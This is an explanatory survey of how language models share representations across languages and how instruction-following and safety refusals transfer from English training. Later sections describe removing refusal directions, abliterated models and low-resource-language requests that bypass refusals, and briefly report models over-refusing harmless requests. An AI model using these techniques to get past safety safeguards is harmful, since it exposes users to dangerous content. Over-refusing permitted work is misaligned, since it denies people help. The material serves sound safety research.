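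Languages can also share representations of grammar. *On the Similarity of Circuits Across Languages* examined how the model Gemma 2B makes verbs agree with their subjects in English and Spanish. In both languages, one component writes a signal for the subject's number (singular or plural) into the last token's vector, and a small set of units in the final layers reads it. The signal has the same direction in both languages, and altering it changes which verb form the model predicts. *The Same but Different* found evidence that models use the same circuit for English and Chinese where the two grammars work the same way.

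### The opposite of "small" in three languages

Patching moves a whole vector at once, without showing what the vector contains. *Circuit Tracing*, a methods paper from Anthropic, describes a way to break the model's calculation into smaller pieces. The researchers train a more interpretable component to imitate parts of the model. Its units, called features, tend to respond to recognisable things, such as a topic or a language. The researchers then trace which features influence which others on a given prompt.

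In 2025 Anthropic applied this method to its model Claude 3.5 Haiku, asking it for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. The same core features for smallness and oppositeness were active in all three languages and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model then expressed in the language of the question.

The company's researchers tested this by swapping features. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt, the model gave a synonym of "small" in the language of each question. Replacing the features for "small" with those for "hot" in the same way produced the opposite of "hot", again in the language of the question. A third swap changed only the language of the answer. The synonym swap worked only when the researchers made the new features several times stronger than normal, which suggests that they had found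 only part of the mechanism.

To measure how common shared features are, Anthropic researchers recorded which features became active on paragraphs about many topics and on translations of those paragraphs. They divided the number of features active in both versions by the number active in either. The overlap was low in the first and last layers and high in the middle. Anthropic reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The increase was especially large between Chinese and English or French, which use a different script from Chinese. Two models are too few to show how sharing grows with size, or whether size is the cause.

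### Is the common representation English?

Llama 2 learned from text that was 89.7% English and 0.13% Chinese, so it might handle Chinese by translating it into English internally. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky et al., 2024) tests for this with the logit lens. Normally, a model converts only the last layer's vector into probabilities for the next token. The logit lens applies that conversion to earlier layers, as though the model had stopped there.

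When Llama 2 translated the French "fleur" into Chinese, the logit lens showed the English "flower" in intermediate layers and the Chinese word only near the end. In the 80-layer version of the model, no language stood out before layer 40. English dominated from layer 41 to layer 70, and Chinese dominated after that.

Wendler and colleagues proposed that the model works with concepts rather than translating into English and back, and that English words lie closest to those concepts because the model was trained on so much English. They measured how much of each vector pointed in directions that affect the choice of the next token. This share was about 20% through the middle layers and rose to 30% only as Chinese replaced English, so most of the vector held something other than an English word.

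Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make their key decisions in a space centered on English. They had four models write sentences in other languages and checked, word by word, whether the English equivalent appeared in the logit lens. For Mandarin, it appeared for 71% of words in Gemma 2, 69% in Mixtral, 55% in Llama 3.1 and 41% in Aya 23, which was trained on the most languages. The English equivalent often appeared for nouns and verbs, but rarely for articles and prepositions in Llama and Aya.

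They also tried to steer the models towards particular topics by adding a vector to the models' activations. Vectors derived from English sentences generally worked better than vectors derived from sentences in the language the model was writing. They argue that if the common space were neutral between languages, a vector's source language should make little difference.

The steering result is stronger evidence than the logit lens result because it comes from an intervention. The logit lens can only show tokens from the model's vocabulary, so a language-neutral concept that lies near an English word will look English. *Cost of Reasoning in non-English Languages* (2026) therefore treats the lens as suggestive rather than causal evidence.

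One way to test whether English is necessary is to leave it out of training. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, trained small models on mixtures of five languages in which English made up between 20% and 90% of the data. They trained another on equal parts of French, German, Arabic and Chinese, with no English. For each feature *f*, they calculated

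H(f) = −Σ p(l) log p(l),

where p(l) is the share of the feature's activity that came from language *l*. The result is zero for a feature that responds to one language only, and highest for one that responds equally to all of them. In the 12-layer models, the average rose in the middle layers and fell again towards the end, whatever the mixture. The model without English had the same pattern.

English is not required for languages to share representations, but the overlap between English features and those of other languages rose from 77% to 84% as the proportion of English in the training data increased. These percentages may not hold for large models, since the largest model tested had only 178 million parameters.

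*Language Defaults Before Content* (Qian and Scherrer, 2026) offers a reason why the middle layers can look so English. Qian and Scherrer took passages that a model translated well in one direction and badly in the other, and copied the last token's vector from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they copied the vector from a good run on an unrelated passage. In Gemma 3, which has 34 layers, copying at layer 16 from a run that translated into English usually made the model answer in English. The vector from the unrelated passage worked just as well, so at that depth the vector supplied only a choice of language, without any content.

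Content appeared one layer later. On a reading test with four options, copying the last token's vector from a run that answered the same question correctly gave 22% accuracy at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying from an unrelated question never did better than chance. The model did not settle on a particular language other than English until around layer 24. Qian and Scherrer found the same three stages in two other models. These results count against the idea that a model first drafts its answer in English. However, they changed only the last token's vector, so content could have been present earlier at other tokens.

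The evidence best fits Wendler and colleagues' account, in which the middle layers hold concepts shared by several languages, and these concepts lie closer to English in models trained mostly on English. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes from the research that the central language depends on the training data. It also cites work in which changing English representations affected the code a model wrote, so the shared space may extend beyond human languages.

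*Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools, and found that they explicitly translated requests into English and planned in English. Removing the translation tool made the agents behave less consistently across languages, and the effect was larger for models that had used the tool more. The agents almost never followed an instruction to reason in the language of the task (under 1% compliance). An agent that behaves similarly in Korean and English may therefore do so partly because it produces a written translation, and not only because the two languages share representations.

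### Two invented languages

Experiments on already trained models can show that languages share representations, but not what in the training data caused the sharing. In *Beyond the Rosetta Stone*, Blum, Filippova and colleagues (2025) trained many small models (typically about 2 million parameters) from scratch on data they designed.

The data consisted of thousands of facts about where and when people were born and died, written in two artificial languages. Each language was a set of sentence templates, and the two shared no words except the names, cities and years. Between 0 and 30% of the facts, depending on the model, appeared in both languages. The rest appeared in only one, and the researchers later tested whether the model could complete them in the other. This is like reading in English that Alice Brown was born in Berlin and then having to complete the same statement in Spanish.

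Every model recalled more than 99% of facts in the language in which it had learned them, but accuracy in other languages ranged from 40% to 100%. A test in the original language therefore could not show which models had transferred their knowledge.

The difference arose early in training. In models that later transferred poorly, there was a phase in which sentences in the same language had similar representations even when they stated different facts. In models that transferred well, sentences that stated the same fact grew similar regardless of language. Blum and colleagues summarised this in a language unification score:

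unification = average over facts of [sim(X, Y) / sim(X, X)].

Here X is the set of representations of a fact in one language, and Y is the set for the same fact in another. The function sim is the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If different wordings of a fact have a similarity of 0.8 within a language and 0.6 across languages, the score is 0.75. A score near 1 means that changing the language alters the representation about as much as changing the wording does.

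The score had a correlation of 0.97 with accuracy across languages when the researchers calculated it from the models' internal vectors, and 0.94 when they used gradients, which are the adjustments that each example would make to the parameters during training. The proportion of facts given in both languages also correlated strongly with accuracy, so some of this agreement may reflect differences in the data. But when the researchers used the score to choose among 110 training runs, it worked about as well as a small test across languages, and it needed only training examples.

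### Why some models keep languages apart

Blum and colleagues trace the separation to two properties of the data. A language is *informative* if identifying it helps the model predict the answer, and *extractable* if the model can easily identify it.

Suppose that German texts place 30% of births in Berlin and 1% in Madrid, while Spanish texts do the reverse. The language is then informative, because a model that hasn't yet learned where Alice Brown was born can make fewer errors by predicting Berlin whenever the sentence is in German. Whether the model learns this shortcut early depends on how extractable the language is, meaning how easy it is to recognise. Greek has its own alphabet, so a single word is enough to identify it, but Spanish and Italian are harder to tell apart because they use the same letters and have many similar words. If a language is both informative and extractable,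 the model learns to sort sentences by language before it learns the facts, and it keeps sorting them this way after that has stopped being useful.

The researchers tested each property by changing the data:

- *Informativeness.* They took one set of new facts and added it in two ways. In one version, the additions made every city and year equally common in both languages. In the other, they exaggerated the existing differences. Transfer was consistently worst in the exaggerated version. Balancing the data helped even when no fact appeared in both languages.
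- *Extractability.* They had models read single letters instead of whole words, so that no single token gave the language away. Transfer improved. When they then put one of the languages in capitals, which made it easy to recognise again, transfer got worse.

In tests where no single token revealed the language, using more sentence templates also improved transfer. Using ten times as many facts or training for ten times as long did not improve it.

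These results give a new explanation for why translated text helps in training. It shows the model that two sentences mean the same thing, but it also makes the facts stated in the two languages more alike, so the language predicts the answer less well. The results may also explain why a shared vocabulary helps. In four recent open models, Blum and colleagues compared how many tokens other languages shared with English and how consistently the model answered factual questions in both languages. The two measures had an average correlation of 0.69 (range 0.43 to 0.85). In older translation systems, greater token overlap was also associated with more output in the wrong language.

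### Matching representations without transfer

Large models also fail to recall in one language some facts they learned in another, and work that Blum and colleagues cite indicates that making models larger does not solve the problem. Separate representations are one cause, but Harrasse and colleagues describe others that arise even when languages share the middle layers. Their models' vocabulary split Arabic words into small fragments, which the first layers had to reassemble. The features that turn a concept into a word in the target language could also be too weak. When the researchers fine-tuned a model to improve its Arabic, Chinese or German, most of the change occurred in the last layers.

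Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2024), in *mOthello*, tested whether matching representations are enough. They trained small models to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, with the moves written in several artificial languages. The board is the same in every language, so it stands in for meaning. To measure how well the representations of two languages matched, they trained a small network, or probe, to predict the positions of the pieces from the model's vectors in one language, then applied it to vectors from the other. The table shows the proportion of squares the probe got right, by how many tokens the languages had in common.

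| Pair of languages | No common tokens | 1 | 2 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both use one token per move | 0.53 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| One splits moves into one to three tokens | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.73 | 0.97 |
| One names the row and column separately | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.97 |

Four shared tokens were enough to match the languages almost perfectly. When two languages had no tokens in common but each shared four with a third language, the probe still scored 0.97 between them.

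The model also used these representations to predict moves. Hua and colleagues used a probe trained on one language to edit the model's internal representation of the position while it was working in the other. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new position almost as accurately as when the probe was trained on the same language.

Although the representations matched, learning did not transfer between the languages. The researchers first trained models on games that all began with the same three moves, which left the models room to improve, and then fine-tuned them on more varied games in one language. Play improved in that language but got worse in the other. Learning transferred only when the researchers changed the original training so that the models read either language but always wrote their predictions in one common language. With the simplest languages, fine-tuning in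 one then improved play in the other just as much.

A likely reason is that fine-tuning can improve the last step, which turns the board position into a token of one language, and the other language does not use that step. This would also explain why Blum and colleagues found good transfer in models with unified representations. Their cities and years were spelled the same in both languages, so the models had a common output from the start. Blum and colleagues say that their main findings do not depend on this simplification, but the Othello results give some reason to doubt that. Safety training may also transfer poorly between languages if much of it only adjusts the choice of English words.

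### Which untrained abilities to expect

An untrained ability can depend on details of the training data that nobody chose for that purpose, such as which cities German texts mention. It may also depend on chance. When Hua and colleagues trained a model on 20 languages with no common tokens, only some of the languages formed groups with matching representations, and the researchers could not easily control which languages grouped together.

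Early in training seems to be the time to influence whether languages share representations. In experiments by Blum and colleagues, the languages had separated long before training ended, and further training did not bring them together. A developer who waits until the end to test for transfer may have to retrain the model with different data to get it.

Languages also differ in how much they share. Issam and colleagues trained models on one of 15 languages first and on English later. The neurons that handled grammar overlapped more across languages when the first language's syntax was closer to that of English. This relationship was stronger in models that started training on English later.

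Within a single pair of languages, sharing can vary between kinds of fact. One of Blum and colleagues' models learned years and cities from the same data and recalled both perfectly in the original language. In the other language, it recalled every year but not every city.

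## Does training in English carry over to other languages?

Hua and colleagues' Othello models had matching representations across languages, yet fine-tuning them in one language made them play worse in another. Chatbot developers rely on fine-tuning in one language to improve a model in others, because most fine-tuning data is in English. A model fine-tuned in English usually gets better at following instructions in every language it knows well from pretraining, though it may reply in English to prompts in other languages. Refusals learned in English also carry over, but less evenly.

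### InstructGPT answers in French

GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, continued whatever text it received, so a request could simply produce more requests. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned it into InstructGPT, which tried to do what users asked:

1. GPT-3 learned to imitate good answers that people had written, using about 13,000 prompts.
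2. For another 33,000 prompts, people ranked several answers. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answer they would prefer.
3. The model from the first step answered 31,000 prompts, and training made answers that the reward model scored highly more probable.

For a prompt x, a preferred answer y₁ and a rejected answer y₂, training the reward model means reducing

−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

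where r is the score it gives an answer and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The result is close to zero when the preferred answer scores much higher than the other.

More than 96% of the prompts used to fine-tune InstructGPT were in English. Yet when someone asked it in French for a short story about a frog that travels back to ancient Greece, it wrote one in French. GPT-3 answered the same request with a list of other story ideas. Ouyang and colleagues took this as a sign that such fine-tuning might produce good behaviour on inputs that nobody had supervised.

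The evidence that InstructGPT could follow instructions in other languages was anecdotal. According to the longer version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, OpenAI did not measure this ability and chose the French prompt to illustrate it. InstructGPT also often answered in English when the instruction was in another language.

The transfer could have happened in either network, and an anecdote can't show which. The reward model may have learned from English rankings what a good answer is like in any language, and then taught InstructGPT to answer the few French prompts in the third step. Or InstructGPT itself may have carried over what it learned from English answers.

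### Was it surprising?

Jan Leike, who co-led the project, later wrote on Twitter that OpenAI still did not know why this had happened and that he wished someone would find out. His remark started an argument on a forum for alignment researchers.

The person who opened the discussion thought there was little to explain. They argued that following instructions is the same task in any language, so a model that learns it in English has learned it for French too, much as a system that can drive red cars can drive blue ones. GPT-3 could already read and write French, and there seemed to be only one natural way to extend "follow instructions in English" to a French prompt.

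Others replied that expecting something is different from knowing why it happens. Prehistoric people would not have been surprised when lightning started a fire, but they couldn't have explained it. One participant proposed that fine-tuning mostly changes the parts of the network that deal with concepts, which all languages share, while language-specific parts continue to translate between each language and those concepts. Another asked whether anyone had established that fine-tuning works this way.

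There seems to be more than one natural way to extend training in English to other languages. A set of English examples fits "answer in the user's language" and "answer in English" equally well, and InstructGPT often answered in English when the user wrote in another language. Translation systems trained only on pairs that included English had a similar ambiguity in their data, and they also tended to produce English when asked to translate between two other languages.

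The argument also holds that transfer needs no special explanation once a model is competent in a language. This part is more useful because it leads to a prediction, that a behaviour trained in English should appear in every language the model can use well. The prediction has been roughly right for following instructions and less so for refusing requests.

### Forty examples

Shaham, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Multilingual Instruction Tuning With Just a Pinch of Multilinguality*, ran the kind of controlled comparison that was missing in 2022. They used Google Translate to translate 4,640 English prompts and their answers into 11 other languages, including Spanish and Swahili. They fine-tuned separate copies of Google's model PaLM 2, each on one language, so the training content was the same in every case.

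The researchers tested the models on 617 prompts in each of the 12 languages. A larger PaLM 2 model judged each answer against one from a model fine-tuned entirely in the test language, comparing each pair twice, once in each order. An answer earned 1 point if the judge chose it both times, 0.5 if its two choices differed, and 0 if it chose the other answer both times. The score is the average as a percentage, so 50 means that training in the other language worked as well as training in the test language.

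Every language transferred to the others to some degree. The model trained on Hindi had the lowest average, but it still scored over 30 in nine of the 11 other languages. English, Italian and Spanish transferred best.

Shaham and colleagues then replaced 40 of the English examples, about 1% of the set, with examples spread over the 11 other languages. Scores in those languages rose markedly, even though each had fewer than four examples on average. In another experiment, they added examples in only Arabic, Finnish, Italian, Russian and Swahili to the English data, and scores also improved in the six languages they had left out.

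Four Finnish examples are too few to teach a model much Finnish, so they probably taught the model that the training was not only about English. The number of training languages also made a difference. With the total number of examples fixed, average scores in languages left out of fine-tuning rose to almost 50 as the number of training languages increased from one to four, then levelled off.

Similarity between languages did not seem to affect how well training transferred. Among four Slavic languages, training in Croatian transferred to Russian better than training in Serbian did, although Serbian and Russian both use the Cyrillic alphabet. Croatian and Serbian speakers can largely understand each other, but transfer between the two languages was not especially good. The amount of text in a language in PaLM 2's pretraining data was also only weakly related to how well training in that language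 transferred.

### Models that had read mostly English

PaLM 2 was a favourable case, because Google had emphasised many languages in its pretraining. Shaham and colleagues checked 240 answers from models fine-tuned in one language and prompted in another, and 239 were in the language of the prompt. Models pretrained mostly on English are much worse at replying in the prompt's language.

In *Turning English-centric LLMs Into Polyglots*, Kew, Schottmann and Sennrich (2023) studied several such models, mainly Llama 2. They began with 3,200 English conversations and replaced 200 at a time with conversations in Spanish, then Russian, German, Chinese and French. GPT-3.5 graded the answers to 300 prompts for helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 6. An answer in the wrong language automatically received a 1.

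In the 7-billion-parameter model, performance in English stayed the same throughout. In languages with a moderate or large amount of pretraining text, helpfulness rose sharply once the training data included 200 Spanish conversations, and it levelled off with three training languages. Including the test language among them made no substantial difference. The 70-billion-parameter model needed only two training languages, and in the more common languages it often did as well as in English.

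As the competence argument predicts, Llama 2's scores stayed low in Greek, Hindi and Icelandic, which it had hardly seen in pretraining. Its answers in these languages looked convincing at first and passed a language-detection check, but most were nonsense.

The extra training languages probably taught the model mostly to answer in the language of the question. A helpful English answer to a German question scored 1, the same as a useless one, so a model could raise its score a lot just by switching to German. Adding languages made no difference on a test where the model chose from fixed labels, for example to say whether one sentence contradicts another. Kew and colleagues reach much the same conclusion. They call two to three training languages "necessary and sufficient", which is too strong as a general rule, since PaLM 2 answered in the right language after training on only one.

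These results also cast doubt on whether InstructGPT's French was untrained. If up to 4% of its 13,000 written answers were in languages other than English, there could have been about 500 of them. Shaham and colleagues got a clear improvement from 40 such examples. OpenAI lists French among the other languages, and although its researchers regarded these examples as a tiny minority, a few hundred may have been enough to train the ability.

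### Refusing in twelve languages

Safety training depends even more visibly on English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, July 2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were in English only. The paper introduces RefusEU, a dataset of harmful requests in 12 European languages. Each request comes with a refusal and a harmful answer, and preference training makes the refusal more probable relative to the harmful answer.

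They trained Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, starting from versions that other developers had modified to stop refusing requests. They tested each model on 1,400 new requests per language, covering 14 categories of harm. Two classifier models labeled the answers, and a third model's label was used when they disagreed. The table gives the compliance rate, which is the percentage of requests that got a harmful answer. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

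| Training data | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6 | 3.9 | 0.6 | 5.2 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4 | 2.9 | 1.2 | 2.9 |
| All twelve | 34,668 | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

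Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is insufficient. That is a fair standard for safety, but the table also shows that training on fewer than 3,000 English examples removed most of the harmful answers in 11 other languages.

They also write that the balanced mixture of all 12 languages gave the lowest rates at both model sizes, but their figures show this only for the 70B model. For the 8B model, the balanced mixture had the highest overall average of the four, 3.5%, compared with 2.5% for English alone.

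The balanced mixture had 12 times as many examples as the English one, so its advantage in the 70B model may come partly from quantity. Both models had also been through Meta's safety training before other developers removed their refusals. The English examples may have revived a habit of refusing that the models had once learned in several languages, which would be easier than teaching it from nothing. The results could therefore overstate how far refusals would spread in a model that had never learned to refuse.

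After English-only training, the 70B model gave harmful answers to 0.05% of English requests, 13.5% of Slovak ones and 19.8% of Slovenian ones (about 277 of 1,400). Before the training, it had given harmful answers to 73% of the Slovenian requests, so it could understand and answer them, and a lack of competence cannot explain the gap. A trained behaviour therefore does not always appear where the model is competent.

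### Which language to train in

Krasnodębska and colleagues also trained the 8B model on each language separately. The table gives compliance rates for some of these runs. The average covers the 11 languages not used in training.

| Training language | Same language | Average of the other 11 | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.9 | 2.7 | 6.2 (Latvian) |
| French | 1.1 | 3.7 | 13.4 (Italian) |
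| Spanish | 0.8 | 8.9 | 23.8 (Latvian) |
| Czech | 1.2 | 8.9 | 18.8 (Latvian) |
| Lithuanian | 5.0 | 16.0 | 26.6 (English) |
| Latvian | 8.1 | 22.0 | 35.0 (English) |

Transfer was far from symmetrical. Training in English brought the rate in Latvian down to 6.2%, but the rate in English was still 35% after training in Latvian. Training in Latvian left the rate in Latvian at 8.1%, so on these figures a developer who could train in only one of the two languages would protect Latvian speakers better by choosing English.

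The researchers see signs that refusals transfer well between related languages, such as Polish and Czech or Portuguese and Spanish. Training in Spanish left a rate of only 1.9% in Portuguese, and training in Portuguese left 2.1% in Spanish. But the French-trained model did worst in Italian, and the Slovak-trained model had a rate of 17.1% in Slovenian, where the English-trained one had 2.1%. Lithuanian and Latvian are each other's closest relatives in the set, but training in Latvian protected German and French better than it protected Lithuanian. The choice of training language seems to matter at least as much as its similarity to the test language, which agrees with what Shaham and colleagues found for instructions.

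### English to Italian

Wu and Brandao (2026), in *AI Safety Lost in Translation*, found much less reliable transfer between just two languages, English and Italian. They fine-tuned small models from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 families on safety examples, either in English alone or in both languages. Most of the models were less safe in Italian. English-only training sometimes brought no improvement in Italian, and it made some models worse. Adding Italian examples did not reliably solve the problem, since bilingual training repeatedly did worse than other methods. Changing the instructions in the prompt was generally more effective.

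In the RefusEU experiments, by contrast, English-only training reduced the 8B model's compliance rate in Italian from 64.3% to 2.9%. Both results involve the same languages, so the distance between languages cannot explain the difference. One likely reason is that the models had different starting points. A model whose refusals have been removed has much room to improve, and it may have kept most of what it needs to refuse. An ordinary released model already refuses many requests, so further training has less to add and can disrupt its existing refusals.

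The training methods also differed. Wu and Brandao used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates good answers. Preference training also shows the model a bad answer to the same request and trains it to avoid that answer. Finding out how much this matters would require an experiment with both methods on the same models.

### When a larger model is less safe

Larger models are usually better at carrying instruction-following over to other languages, as Kew and colleagues found. But after English-only safety training, the 70B model was nearly three times as likely as the 8B model to answer harmful requests in the smaller languages.

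The 8B model may have seemed safer in Slovenian partly because it sometimes answered in English, where it had learned to refuse. English-only training made it much more likely to reply in the wrong language. The share of its answers in the language of the request fell by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, while the 70B model almost always answered in the language of the request. Consistent with this explanation, Krasnodębska and colleagues found that forcing smaller models to keep to the user's language can make them less safe. A larger model can therefore be better at using a language without being better at refusing in it, though the 70B model was the safer one when the training data covered all 12 languages.

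### Following, refusing and toxic language

The standard for success also differs between behaviours. If English training makes an assistant 90% as good in Slovenian as Slovenian training would have, most users will be satisfied. But if it teaches the assistant to refuse 90% of dangerous requests in Slovenian, someone who tries ten can expect to get one answered. So similar amounts of transfer can be enough for following instructions but too little for safety.

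When a user asks for help with a crime in another language, the model's tendency to refuse competes with its tendency to follow instructions, which also carries over from English. If refusal carries over less strongly than instruction-following, the model will tend to help.

Toxic language, such as insults and slurs, may be easier to reduce. Krasnodębska and colleagues also tested their models on two multilingual toxicity benchmarks. Before preference training, about 20% of outputs in each language were harmful. Afterwards, the rate was below 5% with every training mixture, including English alone, and the differences between mixtures were minor. A general shift towards milder language may be enough to do well on these benchmarks, whereas refusing well requires a model to recognise what a request is for.

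### What counts as a safe answer

A compliance rate counts harmful answers, but an answer can be harmless for reasons that have little to do with safety. The model may have misunderstood the request, written nonsense or switched languages. Cohere Labs' *Mix, Fine-Tune, Break* tested a multilingual model's safety and gave such language confusion its own category. About 44% to 45% of the answers from models fine-tuned in English fell into that category. Even before fine-tuning, about 30% of the model's answers to harmful mixed-language requests were confused. A test with only "safe" and "unsafe" categories would have had to put all these answers in one or the other, and that choice could determine whether the training appeared to transfer.

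A model can also achieve a low compliance rate by refusing too many requests, including harmless ones. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) compares models before and after safety training on harmless requests that sound dangerous, in English and five other languages. GPT-5-mini judged which version's answer was more useful. It preferred the version without safety training more often in most of the other languages than in English, and in many of those cases the training had also given less protection. Users of those languages get a model that is both less helpful and less safe, and a test made up only of harmful requests would not show the loss of helpfulness.

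Translated tests can miss some harmful requests, because people in different places ask for harmful things in different terms. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) compares literal translations with requests adapted to the local culture. Both kinds were only weakly connected to the models' internal representations involved in safety in English. The evidence is correlational, but it gives a reason to expect weaker transfer to languages with little data.

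### Training the shared parts

The mechanism proposed on the forum requires fine-tuning to change parts of the network that all languages use. Ordinary fine-tuning may not change those parts, particularly when it only adjusts word choice, as Hirata and colleagues found much of safety training does.

In *Who Bridges Safety?* (2026), researchers identified pathways in the network that carry safety information across languages and concentrated safety training on them. To test transfer in Google's Gemma 2 9B, they removed Bengali, Korean, Afrikaans, Hungarian or Nepali from the training data, one at a time, and then tested the model in the missing language. They report that safe behaviour generalised to that language, and that success depended on where in the network they trained rather than on how many parameters they changed. If this holds in other models, both sides of the forum argument were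 partly right. A behaviour can carry over because languages share the parts of the network that produce it, but training in English won't necessarily change those parts.

When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, the language of that reasoning may also matter. In *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not “Just Translate the Prompt”*, Al Sahili reports a five-week experiment from early 2026 in which safety training with translated reasoning worked better than training in English alone, often even on tests in English.

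## Do refusals in different languages use the same internal mechanism?

After safety training in English alone, the larger of the models that Krasnodębska and colleagues tested gave harmful answers to almost no English requests but to a fifth of Slovenian ones. The model might have a separate refusal mechanism for each language, with the Slovenian one poorly trained, or a single shared mechanism that Slovenian requests often fail to trigger. Separate mechanisms would each need their own training, while a shared one might only need a stronger signal to trigger it. Experiments on open models point mostly to a shared mechanism, but many harmful requests barely activate it in languages with little training data.

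### A direction measured from averages

Researchers record a model's internal state (its vector at a chosen layer and token) for many harmful requests and many harmless ones, average each group and subtract:

r = (average state on harmful requests) − (average state on harmless requests).

The result is the refusal direction. Suppose a state had only two numbers, and the averages were (6, 3) for harmful requests and (1, 3) for harmless ones. The direction would be (5, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number. Real states have thousands of numbers, and the direction usually involves many of them.

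Harmful and harmless requests also differ in topic and wording, so the direction might have nothing to do with refusing. Researchers test this by removing the part of the model's internal state that lies along the direction, or by adding to it. If the model stops refusing after the removal and refuses more after the addition, the direction influences refusal. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arditi and colleagues found both effects in English in 2024, and then tests other languages.

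### Fourteen languages

Wang and colleagues used Google Translate to put harmful and harmless English requests into 13 other languages, including German, Chinese, Thai and Yoruba. They tested each model on 572 harmful requests per language. A classifier then labeled each answer as a refusal or not, based on its English translation.

Removing the English direction greatly increased compliance in every language where the models had been refusing. Removing a direction measured in any one of German, Chinese or Thai led three models to answer roughly 90% or more of harmful requests across the other languages. If each language had its own mechanism, removing a direction measured on Thai requests should have left refusals in German intact. Strengthening the English direction reduced compliance, to zero in most languages for Gemma 2 9B. The directions from different languages were also nearly parallel,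 which would explain why a direction measured in one language works in others.

Yoruba was the exception. The same three models answered between 57% and 83% of harmful Yoruba requests before any intervention, and strengthening the English direction in Gemma 2 lowered its rate only from 58% to 28%.

A larger model provides similar evidence. Other developers had permanently removed a refusal direction from the 70B model that Krasnodębska and colleagues retrained, which raised its average compliance rate across the 12 languages from 3.0% to 67.9%.

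### Why refusals still fail

Models refuse less in some of these languages, even if one direction controls refusal in all of them. Wang and colleagues argue that this is because models separate harmful requests from harmless ones less clearly outside English. The two kinds of request form distinct groups inside the model in English, but the groups lie closer together in other languages, where the harmful requests that a model answered always fell between them.

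They measured the separation with a silhouette score. For each request, let a be its average distance from requests of the same kind and b its average distance from requests of the other kind. Its score is

(b − a) / max(a, b),

which is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when they overlap. These are the average scores for Llama 3.1 8B, with its compliance rates before any intervention.

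| Language | Silhouette score | Compliance rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.50 | 1.9 |
| German | 0.22 | 3.5 |
| Chinese | 0.23 | 11.9 |
| Thai | 0.24 | 10.0 |
| Yoruba | 0.32 | 82.9 |

English has the best silhouette score, but the score is little help in identifying which of the other languages are unsafe. Yoruba has the second-best score and by far the worst compliance rate. Wang and colleagues explain that harmful Yoruba requests form a compact group, which raises the score even though the group lies close to the harmless one. That may be right, but it would make the silhouette score a poor measure of the distance between the groups, which their account depends on.

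Another intervention supports the account better. The researchers measured the average difference between a model's internal states for harmful requests it answered and for those it refused. When they subtracted this difference from the states for the answered requests, the model refused nearly all of them.

### Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik

Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the 2025 study, so it was unclear whether it was typical. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, repeated the experiments on Qwen2.5 14B with three more low-resource languages. Belarusian is closely related to Russian, Bashkir is a Turkic language spoken in Russia, and Tajik is close to Persian but uses the Cyrillic alphabet. Before any intervention, the model answered 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0%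 in Tajik.

Strengthening the English direction cut compliance to about 1% in Belarusian, 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. Ivanova emphasises how much compliance remained in Bashkir and Tajik, but it is at least as striking that a direction measured only on English requests more than halved compliance in languages where the model had rarely refused before. However, strengthening a refusal direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests, so the fall does not mean that the model became better at recognising harm.

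The next table gives compliance rates after Ivanova removed a direction. The rows show the language in which the direction was measured, and the columns show the language of the requests.

| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Bashkir | Tajik |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9 | 24.7 | 87.9 | 92.0 |
| English | 99.8 | 99.8 | 97.7 | 99.1 |
| Belarusian | 93.2 | 95.5 | 89.5 | 96.5 |
| Bashkir | 5.9 | 43.9 | 72.2 | 84.6 |
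| Tajik | 33.2 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 92.0 |

Removing the English direction raised compliance by 75 points in Belarusian but by only 10 in Bashkir. This is partly a ceiling effect, since compliance cannot exceed 100% and in Bashkir it started close to that. Ivanova therefore divided each change by the largest increase possible:

Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (100 − rate before).

For Bashkir requests with the English direction removed, this gives (97.7 − 87.9) / (100 − 87.9) = 9.8 / 12.1 = 0.81. Removing the direction produced 81% of the possible increase, so the English direction controls most of the small amount of refusal in Bashkir.

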